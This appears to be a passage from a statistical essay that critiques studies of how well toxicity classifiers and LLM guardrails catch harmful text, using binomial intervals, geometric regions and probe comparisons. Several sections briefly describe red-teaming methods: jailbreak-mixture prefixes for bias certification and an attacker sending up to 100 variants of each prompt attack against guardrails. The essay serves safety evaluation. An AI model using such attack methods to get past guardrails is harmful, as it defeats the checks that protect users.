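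A narrower band, from 0.30 to 0.48, is more practical. Reviewers would see about a third of all harmful texts and 15% of harmless ones. On a forum with 10,000 comments, of which 1% are harmful, they would review about 1,500 comments to find 33 harmful ones. Yadav also notes that a reviewer's decision on a contested text settles who is responsible for it but may not establish an objective truth, because there may be none. If disputed texts account for the crowding near BERT's boundary, many of the reviews would involve such texts.

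*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses the limits of the review band by measuring the results at each of a range of possible thresholds. The same approach would suit coverage. Plotting coverage and false alarms at every threshold takes no more work than measuring them at two, and would have shown at once how steep BERT's curve is.

Texts can also be chosen for review without using the score. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares the decision on a clean English text with the decision on a code-mixed version, which mixes English with another language, and sends the text to a reviewer if the two differ. This selects texts whose classification depends on wording, including high-scoring texts whose score could drop after a small change. However, the method needs a second version of every text, and the classifier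 can make the same mistake on both.

Lowering the threshold or adding reviewers does not reduce the crowding, so the developer has to retrain the classifier. For 95% coverage at the optimal threshold, the mean logit of BERT's harmful texts would have to be 1.64 standard deviations above the threshold instead of 0.13. If the spread and the threshold stay the same, the mean has to rise by about 1.1 logits. The training has to move harmful texts away from harmless ones, because raising every logit equally would only have the same effect as lowering the threshold. Afterwards, the developer has to choose the threshold and estimate the coverage again, preferably on texts not used in training.

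## Bounding the miss rate by counting

The 55% coverage estimate for BERT assumes that the logits of harmful texts follow a bell curve. An older method bounds recall without assuming any distribution for the logits. An evaluator draws harmful texts at random from the population of interest, counts how many the classifier flags, and calculates which values of the true recall are compatible with that count. The method needs only the classifier's decisions, so it covers the tokenizer and the backbone as well as the head, and works on hosted services whose weights are secret.

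### The exact binomial interval

Let q be the classifier's true recall in the population at a fixed threshold. If n texts are independent random draws, the probability that the classifier flags exactly j of them is

C(n, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts out of n. Clopper and Pearson, two statisticians, showed in 1934 how to turn an observed count k into an interval for q. For 95% confidence, the lower limit is the value of q at which a count of k or more has a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which a count of k or fewer has a probability of 2.5%.

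At its optimal threshold, the BERT classifier flagged 86 of the 100 harmful evaluation texts. The 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from 77.6% to 92.1%. At the lower limit, it would flag 86 or more texts only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, it would flag 86 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If a classifier flags all n texts, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is the recall q for which qⁿ = 0.025, which is 96.4% for n = 100.

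The 95% means that if many people repeated the experiment with fresh random texts, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true recall. The true recall is a fixed number, so any one interval either contains it or doesn't. The interval is called exact because the 95% guarantee holds for every sample size and every value of q, without a normal approximation. It's usually slightly wider than necessary because counts are whole numbers, so the limits can't be set to give exactly 95% coverage.

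A confidence level also applies to one statement at a time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a one-sided version of this interval for randomised smoothing, with a million noisy copies of each prompt. It claims 99% confidence for each of its 50 prompts separately, not for all 50 together. If each certificate had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate among the 50 would be 39%.

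### Observed recall and modelled coverage

| At the optimal threshold | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged, of 100 | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| 95% interval for recall | 78% to 92% | 76% to 91% | 96% to 100% |
| Coverage from the Gaussian model | 55% | 90% | 80% |

The coverage that Kezins and colleagues calculated for GPT-2 lies inside its interval, but their figures for BERT and Llama lie far below the intervals for those models. Chance does not plausibly explain these gaps. If BERT's true recall were 55%, it would flag 86 or more of 100 random texts less than once in a billion tries. If Llama's true recall were 80%, it would flag all 100 about once in five billion tries. The agreement for GPT-2 only weakly supports its Gaussian model, because an interval 15 points wide would also have contained many other figures.

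One possible explanation is that Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 100 harmful texts, which makes the observed recall too high. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the permitted error among all the choices they could have made. If they could have picked any of the 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, each gets 1/99 of the 5% error. All 99 lower limits then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, whichever threshold they picked. With this correction, BERT's recall is at least 71%, still well above 55%.

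The lower limit of 96.4% for Llama needs no correction. Llama's threshold is the lowest score of the 100 texts, and recall at that threshold can be q or less only if all 100 texts came from the top-scoring share q of the population. The probability of that is q¹⁰⁰, the same expression as before. The choice of thresholds can't explain either gap.

The evaluation texts may also differ from the construction texts. All 100 appear to come from the same 10,000 ToxiGen records, but Kezins and colleagues don't say whether they drew them at random. If they took 100 consecutive records from a sorted file, for example, the texts might cover only one or two of the 13 minority groups, and the interval would apply only to those groups.

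The remaining explanation is that the Gaussians fit poorly. This is a likely explanation for Llama because its covariance matrices are diagonal. BERT's single Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the actual logits of the construction texts, so only its assumed shape can be wrong.

A better-fitting curve would raise BERT's coverage, but its margin is thin whether its recall is 55% or 86%. In any distribution, the top 86% of values average at most √(0.14 / 0.86) ≈ 0.40 standard deviations above the overall mean. BERT's mean logit is 0.13 standard deviations above the optimal threshold, and the standard deviation is at most about 0.74. If BERT flags 86% of the construction texts, the flagged ones exceed the threshold by at most about 0.39 logits on average, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.58.

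Counting the flagged texts among the 10,000 would decide between the explanations. Kezins and colleagues have already run their classifiers on all of them to find the lowest scores, so they would only need to compare each score with the threshold. If BERT flags about 5,500, the bell curve describes the construction set well and the evaluation texts are unusually easy. If it flags about 8,600, the curve is wrong. With 10,000 independent texts, the interval around 86% would extend less than one percentage point on either side.

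### How many texts a guarantee needs

An operator who wants a guarantee usually cares only about the lower limit on recall, and can put the whole 5% error on that side. If the classifier flags all n randomly sampled harmful texts, its recall is at least q with 95% confidence when qⁿ ≤ 0.05. A larger sample can support the same guarantee even if the classifier misses a few texts.

| Recall to establish | Texts needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
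|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

A classifier has to be considerably better than the target to pass reliably. One with a true recall of 99.9% has a 74% chance of flagging all 299 texts, while one with a recall of exactly 99% has only a 5% chance.

Finding harmful texts takes more work than scoring them. On a forum where 1% of comments are harmful, a random sample needs about 30,000 comments to yield 299 harmful ones, and somebody has to read them all. Reading only the comments the classifier flagged would be much quicker, but that sample would leave out the harmful comments it missed, which are the ones the operator wants to count.

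Wrong labels limit what counting can establish. If 0.5% of the texts labelled harmful are really harmless, a sample of 2,995 contains about 15 of them. A perfect classifier would leave all 15 unflagged, and we would count them as misses. With labels as disputed as ToxiGen's, counting could not guarantee a 99.9% catch rate until people had checked the texts.

Overall recall can also be high even when recall for one group is low. To show that recall is at least 99% for each of ToxiGen's 13 groups, with 95% confidence that all 13 statements are true, we would need the classifier to flag all 554 of 554 texts about each group, or 7,202 in total.

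### Choosing a setting on separate texts

The cleanest way to avoid the problem with Kezins and colleagues' thresholds is to choose the setting on one set of texts and count the misses on another. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, for guardrails that consist of a general language model instructed to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. If such a guardrail gives no score, it has no threshold to set, so the operator has to adjust the wording of the instructions instead.

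In the simpler of the two methods, a program writes 20 candidate instructions using only training data. The method then uses a separate certification set to compute an upper limit on each candidate's miss rate. From the candidates whose limit is below a target, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless texts. The Bonferroni correction divides the total permitted error of 10% equally among the 20 candidates, so each is allowed 0.5%.

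This correction makes certification harder when data are scarce. One dataset, a collection of prompts that try to override a model's instructions, has only 149 attacks in its certification set. With 20 candidates, each can miss at most 5 of these attacks to be certified at a miss rate of 10% or less. A single candidate fixed in advance could miss 9. None of the 20 passed at this target with either of the two language models that served as guardrails. In 4 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and target for prompt attacks, the method could not certify any candidate.

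The second method uses the certification results to guide further rewriting. This is normally forbidden, because instructions tuned to the certification texts would perform better on them than on new ones. Jawad and colleagues avoid the problem by releasing only limited information about each result and setting aside part of the permitted error to account for it. This method certified something in all 12 cases.

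On test texts that neither method had used, every certified guardrail stayed within its target miss rate. Jawad and colleagues then repeated the second method on 50 random splits of one dataset, with a target of 20%. It certified a guardrail on 49 of the splits, and all 49 met the target on the test texts, although the guarantee required only 90% to do so. The average miss rate was 9%, which shows that the bounds are conservative.

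### Certificates for biased responses

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, also used the interval to certify what language models write, bounding the probability that a model treats two demographic groups alike. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the group mentioned, such as a request to complete a sentence about a male or female worker. They put the same randomly generated prefix before both prompts, and a bias detector compared the two replies. They used fifty random prefixes to compute one certificate for each pair, at 95% confidence.

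The prefixes came from three distributions: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks with a few tokens changed, and a jailbreak with random noise added to its embedding vectors. The third is possible only with open models. With jailbreak mixtures and 250 pairs about professions, the average limits on the probability of an unbiased result were as follows.

| Model | Average limits | Unbiased with the unmodified main jailbreak |
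|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22% to 42% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% to 67% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 60% to 83% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4 | 80% to 96% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% to 100% | 99.8% |

The GPT-4 results show the benefit of sampling from a distribution. A test with the unmodified jailbreak found almost no bias, but variations on it produced biased replies often enough to lower even the average upper limit on the rate of unbiased replies to 96%.

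With only 50 samples, no model, however fair, can get a lower limit above 92.9%, the value when all 50 results are unbiased. *Lumos* (2025), a later certification system, uses the same interval with 1,000 samples in one of its examples, which would raise that ceiling to 99.6%. The 95% confidence also doesn't apply to the averages in the table. Each of the 250 certificates has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so up to a dozen wrong ones would be unsurprising.

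The bias detector's errors matter more than the sampling error. In a test by Chaudhary and colleagues, the detector matched human judgement in 76% of cases. Their intervals bound how often the detector finds bias, and its mistakes could make that rate differ from the true rate by more than the width of an interval. They also note that some models got good certificates by refusing to answer, which the detector counts as unbiased.

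### Lower bounds on rare harmful outputs

Counting gives little information about events too rare to appear in the sample. If none of 1,000 outputs is harmful, the interval for the probability of harm runs from 0 to 0.37%, and the lower limit stays at 0 until a harmful output appears. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get a lower bound above 0 for a single fixed prompt.

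A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random with probabilities it calculates from the text so far. Its possible replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies would give the exact probability of harm, but the tree is far too large to search in full. Adding up only the harmful replies found by a partial search gives a lower bound on that probability. Unlike the Clopper–Pearson limits, this bound holds with certainty rather than at a chosen confidence level.

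The search can use any guess about where harmful replies are, because a bad guess lowers the bound but never makes it wrong. Nazeri and colleagues first calculated the difference between the model's average vectors for harmful and harmless replies to the prompt. They then expanded the branches that were fairly probable and pointed in this direction. When the start of a reply was already harmful, they counted every continuation as harmful and stopped expanding that branch.

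They compared both methods with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. One test asked a small Llama model about the best ways to rob a bank. At one of the settings they tried, random sampling produced no harmful reply and gave an interval of 0 to 10% for the probability of harm. The tree search found harmful replies, which proved that the probability isn't zero, and gave a lower bound of 0.00013%. The probability could still be anywhere between 0.00013% and 10%, a range that spans a factor of about 75,000.

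When harmful replies are common, counting works much better than tree search. For a similar prompt to a larger Llama model, 8.6% of the replies sampled at the highest randomness setting were harmful, and the Clopper–Pearson lower limit was 2.4%. The tree search gave a lower limit of only 0.0000004%, because each reply is extremely improbable and a short search can add up the probabilities of only a few.

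The lower bounds that Nazeri and colleagues call sound are sound only relative to the program that labels replies as harmful. In most of their experiments, this program used a list of forbidden words. One list for the bank prompts includes "fire" and "tunnel". Another, for a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, includes Scapy, a general tool for network analysis, so a reply that only warned against using Scapy would count as harmful.

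If the program overlooks a harmful reply, the lower bound is smaller than it could be but still valid, whereas labelling a harmless reply as harmful may push the sum above the true probability of harm. A toxicity classifier could replace the word list, but because the search looks for replies labelled harmful, it would also tend to collect the classifier's false alarms. People would have to read the replies it found before treating the bound as a fact about harm.

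The same idea could in principle give a lower bound on a toxicity classifier's miss rate. If a language model generates the harmful texts, as GPT-3 did for ToxiGen, a search could find texts that the classifier fails to flag and add up their probabilities. The sum would be a proven lower bound on how often that generator produces harmful text that the classifier misses, again provided that people confirmed the labels.

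### Chosen texts, new populations and new models

A bound from random texts, like coverage, doesn't protect against someone who keeps trying. Jawad and colleagues tested their guardrails against an attacker who could send up to 100 variants of each attack and succeeded if any variant got through. The success rate reached 80% against guardrails tuned only for average accuracy, but was at most 7% against one of their certified guardrails, which had a target miss rate of 10%. They point out that the certificate doesn't guarantee this result. The test also used only 30 attacks, and two successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

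The bound also applies only to the population that supplied the sample. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) used one collection of questions to set thresholds on five models' stated confidence, so that at most 20% of the answers that met the threshold would be wrong. On a second collection, before recalibration, all five models' error rates exceeded 20%, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Some of the thresholds lacked an exact binomial certificate, but having one would not have prevented this, because it would cover only the first collection.

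The guarantee also ends when the classifier changes, even if only the backbone is updated and the head stays the same, a case Sahoo and colleagues imitated with noise. The operator can then score the same labelled texts with the new version and count the misses again, without relabelling, provided nobody has used those texts to train the new version or choose its threshold. If a developer tries many versions and keeps the one with the best count, the allowed error probability has to be divided among them, as it was among the 20 candidate instructions.

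## Comparing BERT, GPT-2 and Llama

Kezins and colleagues conclude that small models represent harmful text compactly, while Llama-3.1-8B scatters it too widely for a convex shape to enclose. They also describe the coverage of GPT-2 and Llama as robust and BERT's as volatile. Both conclusions matter for choosing a backbone, but the evidence for them is weak. They infer compactness from the number of unseen texts that fell inside each harmful region, which depends heavily on the length of the vectors. They judge coverage by comparing classifiers at thresholds that allow very different numbers of false alarms.

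### How much unseen text each region captured

Kezins and colleagues built the regions from 9,900 harmful texts, then tested them by counting how many of the 200 evaluation texts fell inside. A region's recall is the share of the 100 harmful evaluation texts it contains. They define its precision as the share of harmless evaluation texts it excludes, which statisticians call specificity. Precision normally means the share of texts inside the region that are harmful, and F1 scores, which they also report, normally use that definition. The table shows what each definition implies.

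| Region | Harmful texts inside, of 100 | Reported precision | Harmless texts inside, their definition | Harmless texts inside, usual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, single box | 83 | 56% | 44 | 65 |
| GPT-2, clustered boxes | about 61 | about 65% | 35 | 33 |
| Llama, single box | 23 | 89% | 11 | 3 |
| Llama, clustered boxes | up to 28 | about 64% | 36 | 16 |

Llama's single box is slight evidence that the paper used its own definition. With 23 harmful texts inside, the usual definition gives 88.46% for three harmless texts and 92% for two, and neither rounds to 89%. If the paper used its own definition throughout, Llama's clustered boxes may have contained more harmless texts than harmful ones, although the 28% and the 64% may come from different cluster sizes.

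BERT's clustered boxes had a precision near 100%, but they captured fewer harmful texts than its single box did. BERT's harmful region can therefore reasonably be called compact, but GPT-2's can't, because its single box contained around half of the harmless texts. The two models are probably about the same size, so size can't explain why their regions differ so much.

High precision is also easy to get in many dimensions, because a text is outside the box if it falls outside along any one axis. Suppose harmless texts have the same average as harmful ones but vary 20% more along each of 768 independent axes. A box around 9,900 harmful texts would then exclude more than three quarters of the harmless ones, even though the two groups almost coincide.

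A fairer comparison would remove the harmless texts from every model's box and then compare recall. Casadio and colleagues have an algorithm for removing them. For each unwanted text inside a box, it moves one side just far enough to exclude that text, choosing the side that loses the fewest wanted texts. The final count would have to use different harmless texts from those used to shrink the boxes.

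### Why boxes miss new text in 4,096 dimensions

Kezins and colleagues interpret Llama's recall of 23% as a sign that the model spreads harm across a "vast and highly dispersed manifold". In their list of limitations, they give another explanation, that boxes work less well in higher dimensions. A short calculation shows how much of the low recall this could explain.

Along one axis, a new text from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 9,900 construction texts and itself. It falls outside the box if it ranks lowest or highest, which has a probability of 2/9,901. To be inside the box, it has to avoid this on all d axes. If the coordinates are independent, the expected recall is

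(1 − 2/9,901)^d

| Number of coordinates | Expected recall |
|---|---|
| 30 | 99% |
| 768 (BERT and the smallest GPT-2) | 86% |
| 1,600 (the largest GPT-2) | 72% |
| 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 44% |

The only model property this formula uses is vector length. It predicts that the box would capture 86% for GPT-2 and 44% for Llama, compared with the measured 83% and 23%. Vector length alone would therefore produce about 42 of the 60 percentage points separating the two models.

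The rotation probably accounts for some of the rest. Singular value decomposition fits the axes to the construction texts, and by chance these texts vary less in some directions than harmful text in general does. If harmful texts varied equally in every direction, the standard deviation of the construction texts along the narrowest of Llama's axes would be only 36% of the true value, and a new text would fall outside the box on that axis alone about one time in six. With 768 axes the figure is 72%, and a new text would fall outside on the narrowest axis less than 1% of the time. But a text that is extreme on one axis is often extreme on several, so the misses are concentrated in fewer texts and recall is higher than the formula suggests. The published numbers aren't enough to work out how far these two effects cancel.

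Recall is also the wrong measure of dispersion. If every Llama representation were ten times as long, the harmful texts would lie ten times as far apart, but the box would grow with them and still capture the same 23 texts. A direct measure would compare the average distance between two harmful texts with the average distance between a harmful and a harmless one. It would also help to draw a box around 9,900 harmless texts and count the new harmless texts it captures. If that box also captured only about a quarter of them in Llama's space, Llama's low recall would have little to do with harm.

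A tighter shape than a box, such as a convex hull, would capture even less. According to *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), new samples rarely fall inside the convex hull of a dataset when there are many dimensions. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that the number of samples needed for them to fall inside grows at least exponentially with the dimension. Boxes need far fewer samples. Under the formula above, a recall of 95% takes about 39 texts per coordinate, or about 30,000 texts for BERT and 160,000 for Llama. The Llama figure is more than the roughly 137,000 statements labelled toxic in ToxiGen.

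### Gaussian regions

Llama's recall rose to as much as 97% with a diagonal Gaussian mixture. Kezins and colleagues counted a text as inside the region if the mixture's density at its representation was above the 5th percentile. Such a region should contain about 95% of harmful texts for any model, as long as new texts resemble the construction texts. The 97% recall therefore shows that the diagonal mixture generalises to new texts from the same source, but it is weak evidence of how well the region separates harmful texts from other texts. Kezins and colleagues report that diagonal matrices generally gave better recall and full matrices better precision.

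Full matrices gave Llama only modest results, and for BERT recall fell as the number of components rose. Estimation error would produce this pattern even if the texts followed a Gaussian perfectly, because a covariance matrix fitted to N texts makes those texts look more typical than new ones. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is larger for new texts than for the fitted ones by a factor of about

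N / (N − d)

With 9,900 texts, the factor is 1.08 for BERT and 1.71 for Llama. The fitted texts' distances vary little in so many dimensions, so the region ends at only about 1.08 times their average squared distance for BERT and 1.03 times for Llama. About half of new harmful texts would fall outside BERT's region, and practically all would fall outside Llama's. Real representations vary more in distance than Gaussian ones, which makes the loss of recall smaller. Dividing BERT's texts equally among three components would raise its factor to 1.30, so recall should fall with more components, as it did.

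Diagonal matrices largely avoid this problem because they have far fewer entries to estimate. One would therefore expect a jump in recall after the switch, like Llama's, from any model with such long vectors.

### Coverage with false alarms included

The coverage figures look different next to the number of harmless texts each classifier flags.

| Classifier and threshold | Coverage | False-positive rate |
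|---|---|---|
| BERT, optimal | 55% | 6% |
| GPT-2, optimal | 90% | 25% |
| BERT, pessimistic | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2, pessimistic | 98% | 83% |
| Llama, both | 80% | 3% |

At the optimal thresholds, GPT-2 has higher coverage than BERT but flags four times as many harmless texts. At the pessimistic thresholds, BERT has higher coverage and flags fewer harmless texts. The gaps in false alarms between the two models are too large to be chance in a sample of 100 harmless texts. For example, the 95% intervals for the false alarm rate at the optimal thresholds are 2% to 13% for BERT and 17% to 35% for GPT-2. Llama's false alarm rate of 3% is not clearly different from BERT's 6%.

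Any classifier can raise its coverage by flagging more text, so a fair comparison sets each threshold to give the same false-positive rate. The published figures are enough to set upper limits on recall for the evaluation texts. The optimal threshold maximises recall minus the false-positive rate, and for GPT-2 that maximum is 85% − 25% = 60%. At a false-positive rate of 6%, GPT-2's recall is therefore at most 66%. The other limits below follow from the same calculation.

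| False-positive rate | BERT's recall | GPT-2's recall | Llama's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | at most 83% | at most 63% | 100% |
| 6% | 86% | at most 66% | 100% |
| 25% | at least 86% | 85% | 100% |

Llama does best at all three rates on these 200 texts. BERT is at least 20 points ahead of GPT-2 at the 6% rate and at least slightly ahead at the 25% rate.

Coverage is harder to compare in this way. Under the reconstructed bell curve for BERT's harmful texts and the rough one for its harmless texts, a threshold of about 0.27 would give a false-positive rate of 25% and coverage of 91% to 95%, which would remove GPT-2's advantage. A bell curve drawn through GPT-2's two coverage figures and another through its two false-positive rates suggest coverage of about 80% at a false-positive rate of 6%, well above BERT's 55%. But this estimate extends the curves beyond the published thresholds, and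 80% is hard to reconcile with a measured recall of at most 66%. The Gaussian model may therefore rank the two classifiers in the opposite order from the actual counts at low false-positive rates.

To settle this, Kezins and colleagues would need to publish the scores of the harmless texts and, for each Gaussian component, its weight and the mean and standard deviation of its logits. Anyone could then calculate coverage at any false-positive rate. They plot recall against the false-positive rate, but the curves don't give the score at each point, so they can't be matched to coverage. More harmless texts would also help. Measuring a false-positive rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100, and ToxiGen has more than enough.

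### What else differs between the classifiers

Even at equal false-positive rates, differences between the three finished classifiers couldn't be attributed to architecture alone. The table's BERT and GPT-2 entries are for the smallest standard versions, which is an assumption, since Kezins and colleagues don't state which versions they used.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | encoder | decoder | decoder |
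| Parameters | about 110 million | about 124 million | 8 billion |
| Coordinates per vector | 768 | 768 | 4,096 |
| Chat training beforehand | no | no | yes |
| Weights adjusted | all | all | LoRA additions |
| Learning rate below the head | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Longest input, in tokens | 512 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Gaussian components | 1, full | 3, full | 3, diagonal |
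| Training runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models also learned from different text before this training. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, GPT-2 from web pages linked on Reddit, and Llama from a far larger and more recent collection. With only one classifier of each kind, nobody can tell which of these differences produced which result.

BERT and GPT-2 are the closest pair. BERT ranked the evaluation texts better, which could have at least three causes. BERT is an encoder, and it had twice as many passes through the training data. Its original training also included using the front token's vector to judge whether two passages belonged together, whereas GPT-2's last vector was trained only to predict the next word. Much of that difference probably remained after the light training.

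Llama differs from GPT-2 in even more ways. Its LoRA additions had rank 16, so the change to each weight matrix could affect the output in at most 16 directions. But they covered all the linear layers and were trained at a hundred times the learning rate of GPT-2's backbone. Although learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't directly comparable, Llama may well have adapted more to the task, and some of its advantage could come from this rather than from its size.

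Because each classifier was run only once, the differences between them could also be due to chance, especially small ones such as the recall of 86% and 85% at the optimal thresholds. Ten runs of each small classifier would take about twenty hours of GPU time. Training all four sizes of GPT-2 with identical settings would test the effect of size within one architecture, although vector length would also grow, from 768 to 1,600 coordinates. Projecting the larger models' vectors onto 768 axes before drawing the boxes could separate the effect of size from that of vector length.

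### How well other models separate harmful text

Several studies have compared more models than this, though with simpler measurements. A common one is Cohen's d, the difference between the average harmful and harmless text along some direction, divided by the standard deviation within the two classes. If both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, ranking texts along that direction gives an AUC of

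Φ(d / √2)

so a d of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a d of 3 to 0.98.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, tested four instruction-tuned decoders on social media posts about self-harm. They used 200 self-harm posts and 200 controls from X-Sensitive, and 600 posts split evenly between the two from SH-Detection. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token's vector and tested it on held-out posts. They also calculated Cohen's d along the line between the average vectors for self-harm posts and controls. The table gives the results at the layer where each model's probe performed best.

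| Model | Coordinates | X-Sensitive: probe AUC | X-Sensitive: d | SH-Detection: probe AUC | SH-Detection: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.703 | 0.95 | 0.923 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.808 | 1.26 | 0.952 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.804 | 1.14 | 0.972 | 2.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,560 | 0.817 | 0.71 | 0.969 | 1.18 |

The dataset matters at least as much as the model. Every model has a much higher d on SH-Detection than on the other dataset, and the probes' AUCs are 0.14 to 0.22 higher. The smallest model has the lowest AUC on both datasets, but tripling the size of Llama raises the AUC by only 0.02 on one dataset and not at all on the other.

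Gemma has the lowest d on both datasets, even though its probes are among the best. On SH-Detection, its d of 1.18 would correspond to an AUC of only 0.80, compared with the probe's 0.969. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros infer that Gemma spreads the self-harm signal over many directions. Kezins and colleagues say something similar about Llama, but the pattern doesn't follow model size, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama looks much like the 1-billion one. Another, simpler cause may be the scale of Gemma's activations, which appears to be very large. A few coordinates with huge values could dominate the line between the averages while carrying little information about self-harm. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before calculating d would test this.

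The d values are probably too high as well, because the study seems to have found each direction and measured d on the same posts. Two random groups of 200 posts will have slightly different average vectors by chance, and a direction drawn through those averages picks up the difference. If the vectors effectively vary in ten dimensions, this effect alone would give a d of about 0.3, which is a large part of Gemma's 0.71.

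In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by finding the direction on half of their prompts and measuring d on the other half. The prompts were 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions, matched for length. They used contrastive principal component analysis, which finds a direction along which an instruction-tuned model's vectors vary a lot but those of its untuned base version vary little. Across the fourteen models tested this way, d was on average only 0.07 lower on the unseen prompts, and the lowest value was 1.69, for Qwen-2.5-3B. The values of d for the four main models are given below.

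| Model | d on unseen prompts | 95% interval | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.23 | 2.96 to 3.51 | 93.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.97 | 2.68 to 3.24 | 95.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 2.56 to 3.12 | 92.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.71 | 2.50 to 2.95 | 90.4% |

These models are similar in size and in how well they separate the prompts. In a wider set of models, the highest d at any layer didn't rise steadily with size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, it rose from 2.46 with 3 billion parameters to 3.01 with 7 billion and 3.28 with 14 billion, then levelled off at 3.27 with 32 billion. Geometry-Lite's results similarly improved little with size beyond 8 billion parameters. But the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 3.43, while the 8-billion one reached only 2.44.

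The experimental set-up can change d more than the choice of model does. For Llama-3.1-8B alone, Lee and colleagues report values of 2.44, 3.23 and 7.32, depending on how they chose the direction and whether they put the prompt in the model's chat format. The sources of their prompts probably raised d too. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails, and the benign ones from general instruction datasets, so differences in style may have added to the separation, as they did for the probes Wang and colleagues tested.

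The number of hidden dimensions in a model may matter more than its overall size. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, trained linear probes to tell prompts about positive emotions from prompts about negative ones, then tested them on emotions not used in training. Probes on models with more than 2,000 hidden dimensions were clearly more accurate than probes on narrower models. When the researchers plotted the last layer's vectors along the two directions of greatest variation, the two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in narrower ones, including the largest GPT-2.

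Llama-3.1-8B is above both limits, and BERT and GPT-2 are below them, which fits Llama's much better ranking of the evaluation texts. But Teo and colleagues measured emotion, not harm, because the narrow models they wanted to include have no safety-trained versions. Their wider models also tend to be larger and newer, with more training data, so the apparent effect of vector length may come from any of these differences. Two classes can also overlap in a plot of two directions but be well separated along a third.

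BERT's AUC of 0.956 shows that a model with 768 coordinates can separate harmful from harmless text quite well along a single direction. A minimum width found by probing models that weren't trained for the task may not apply to a fully fine-tuned classifier like this one. Both 2026 studies tested only decoders, so they can't show whether BERT did better than GPT-2 because it is an encoder.
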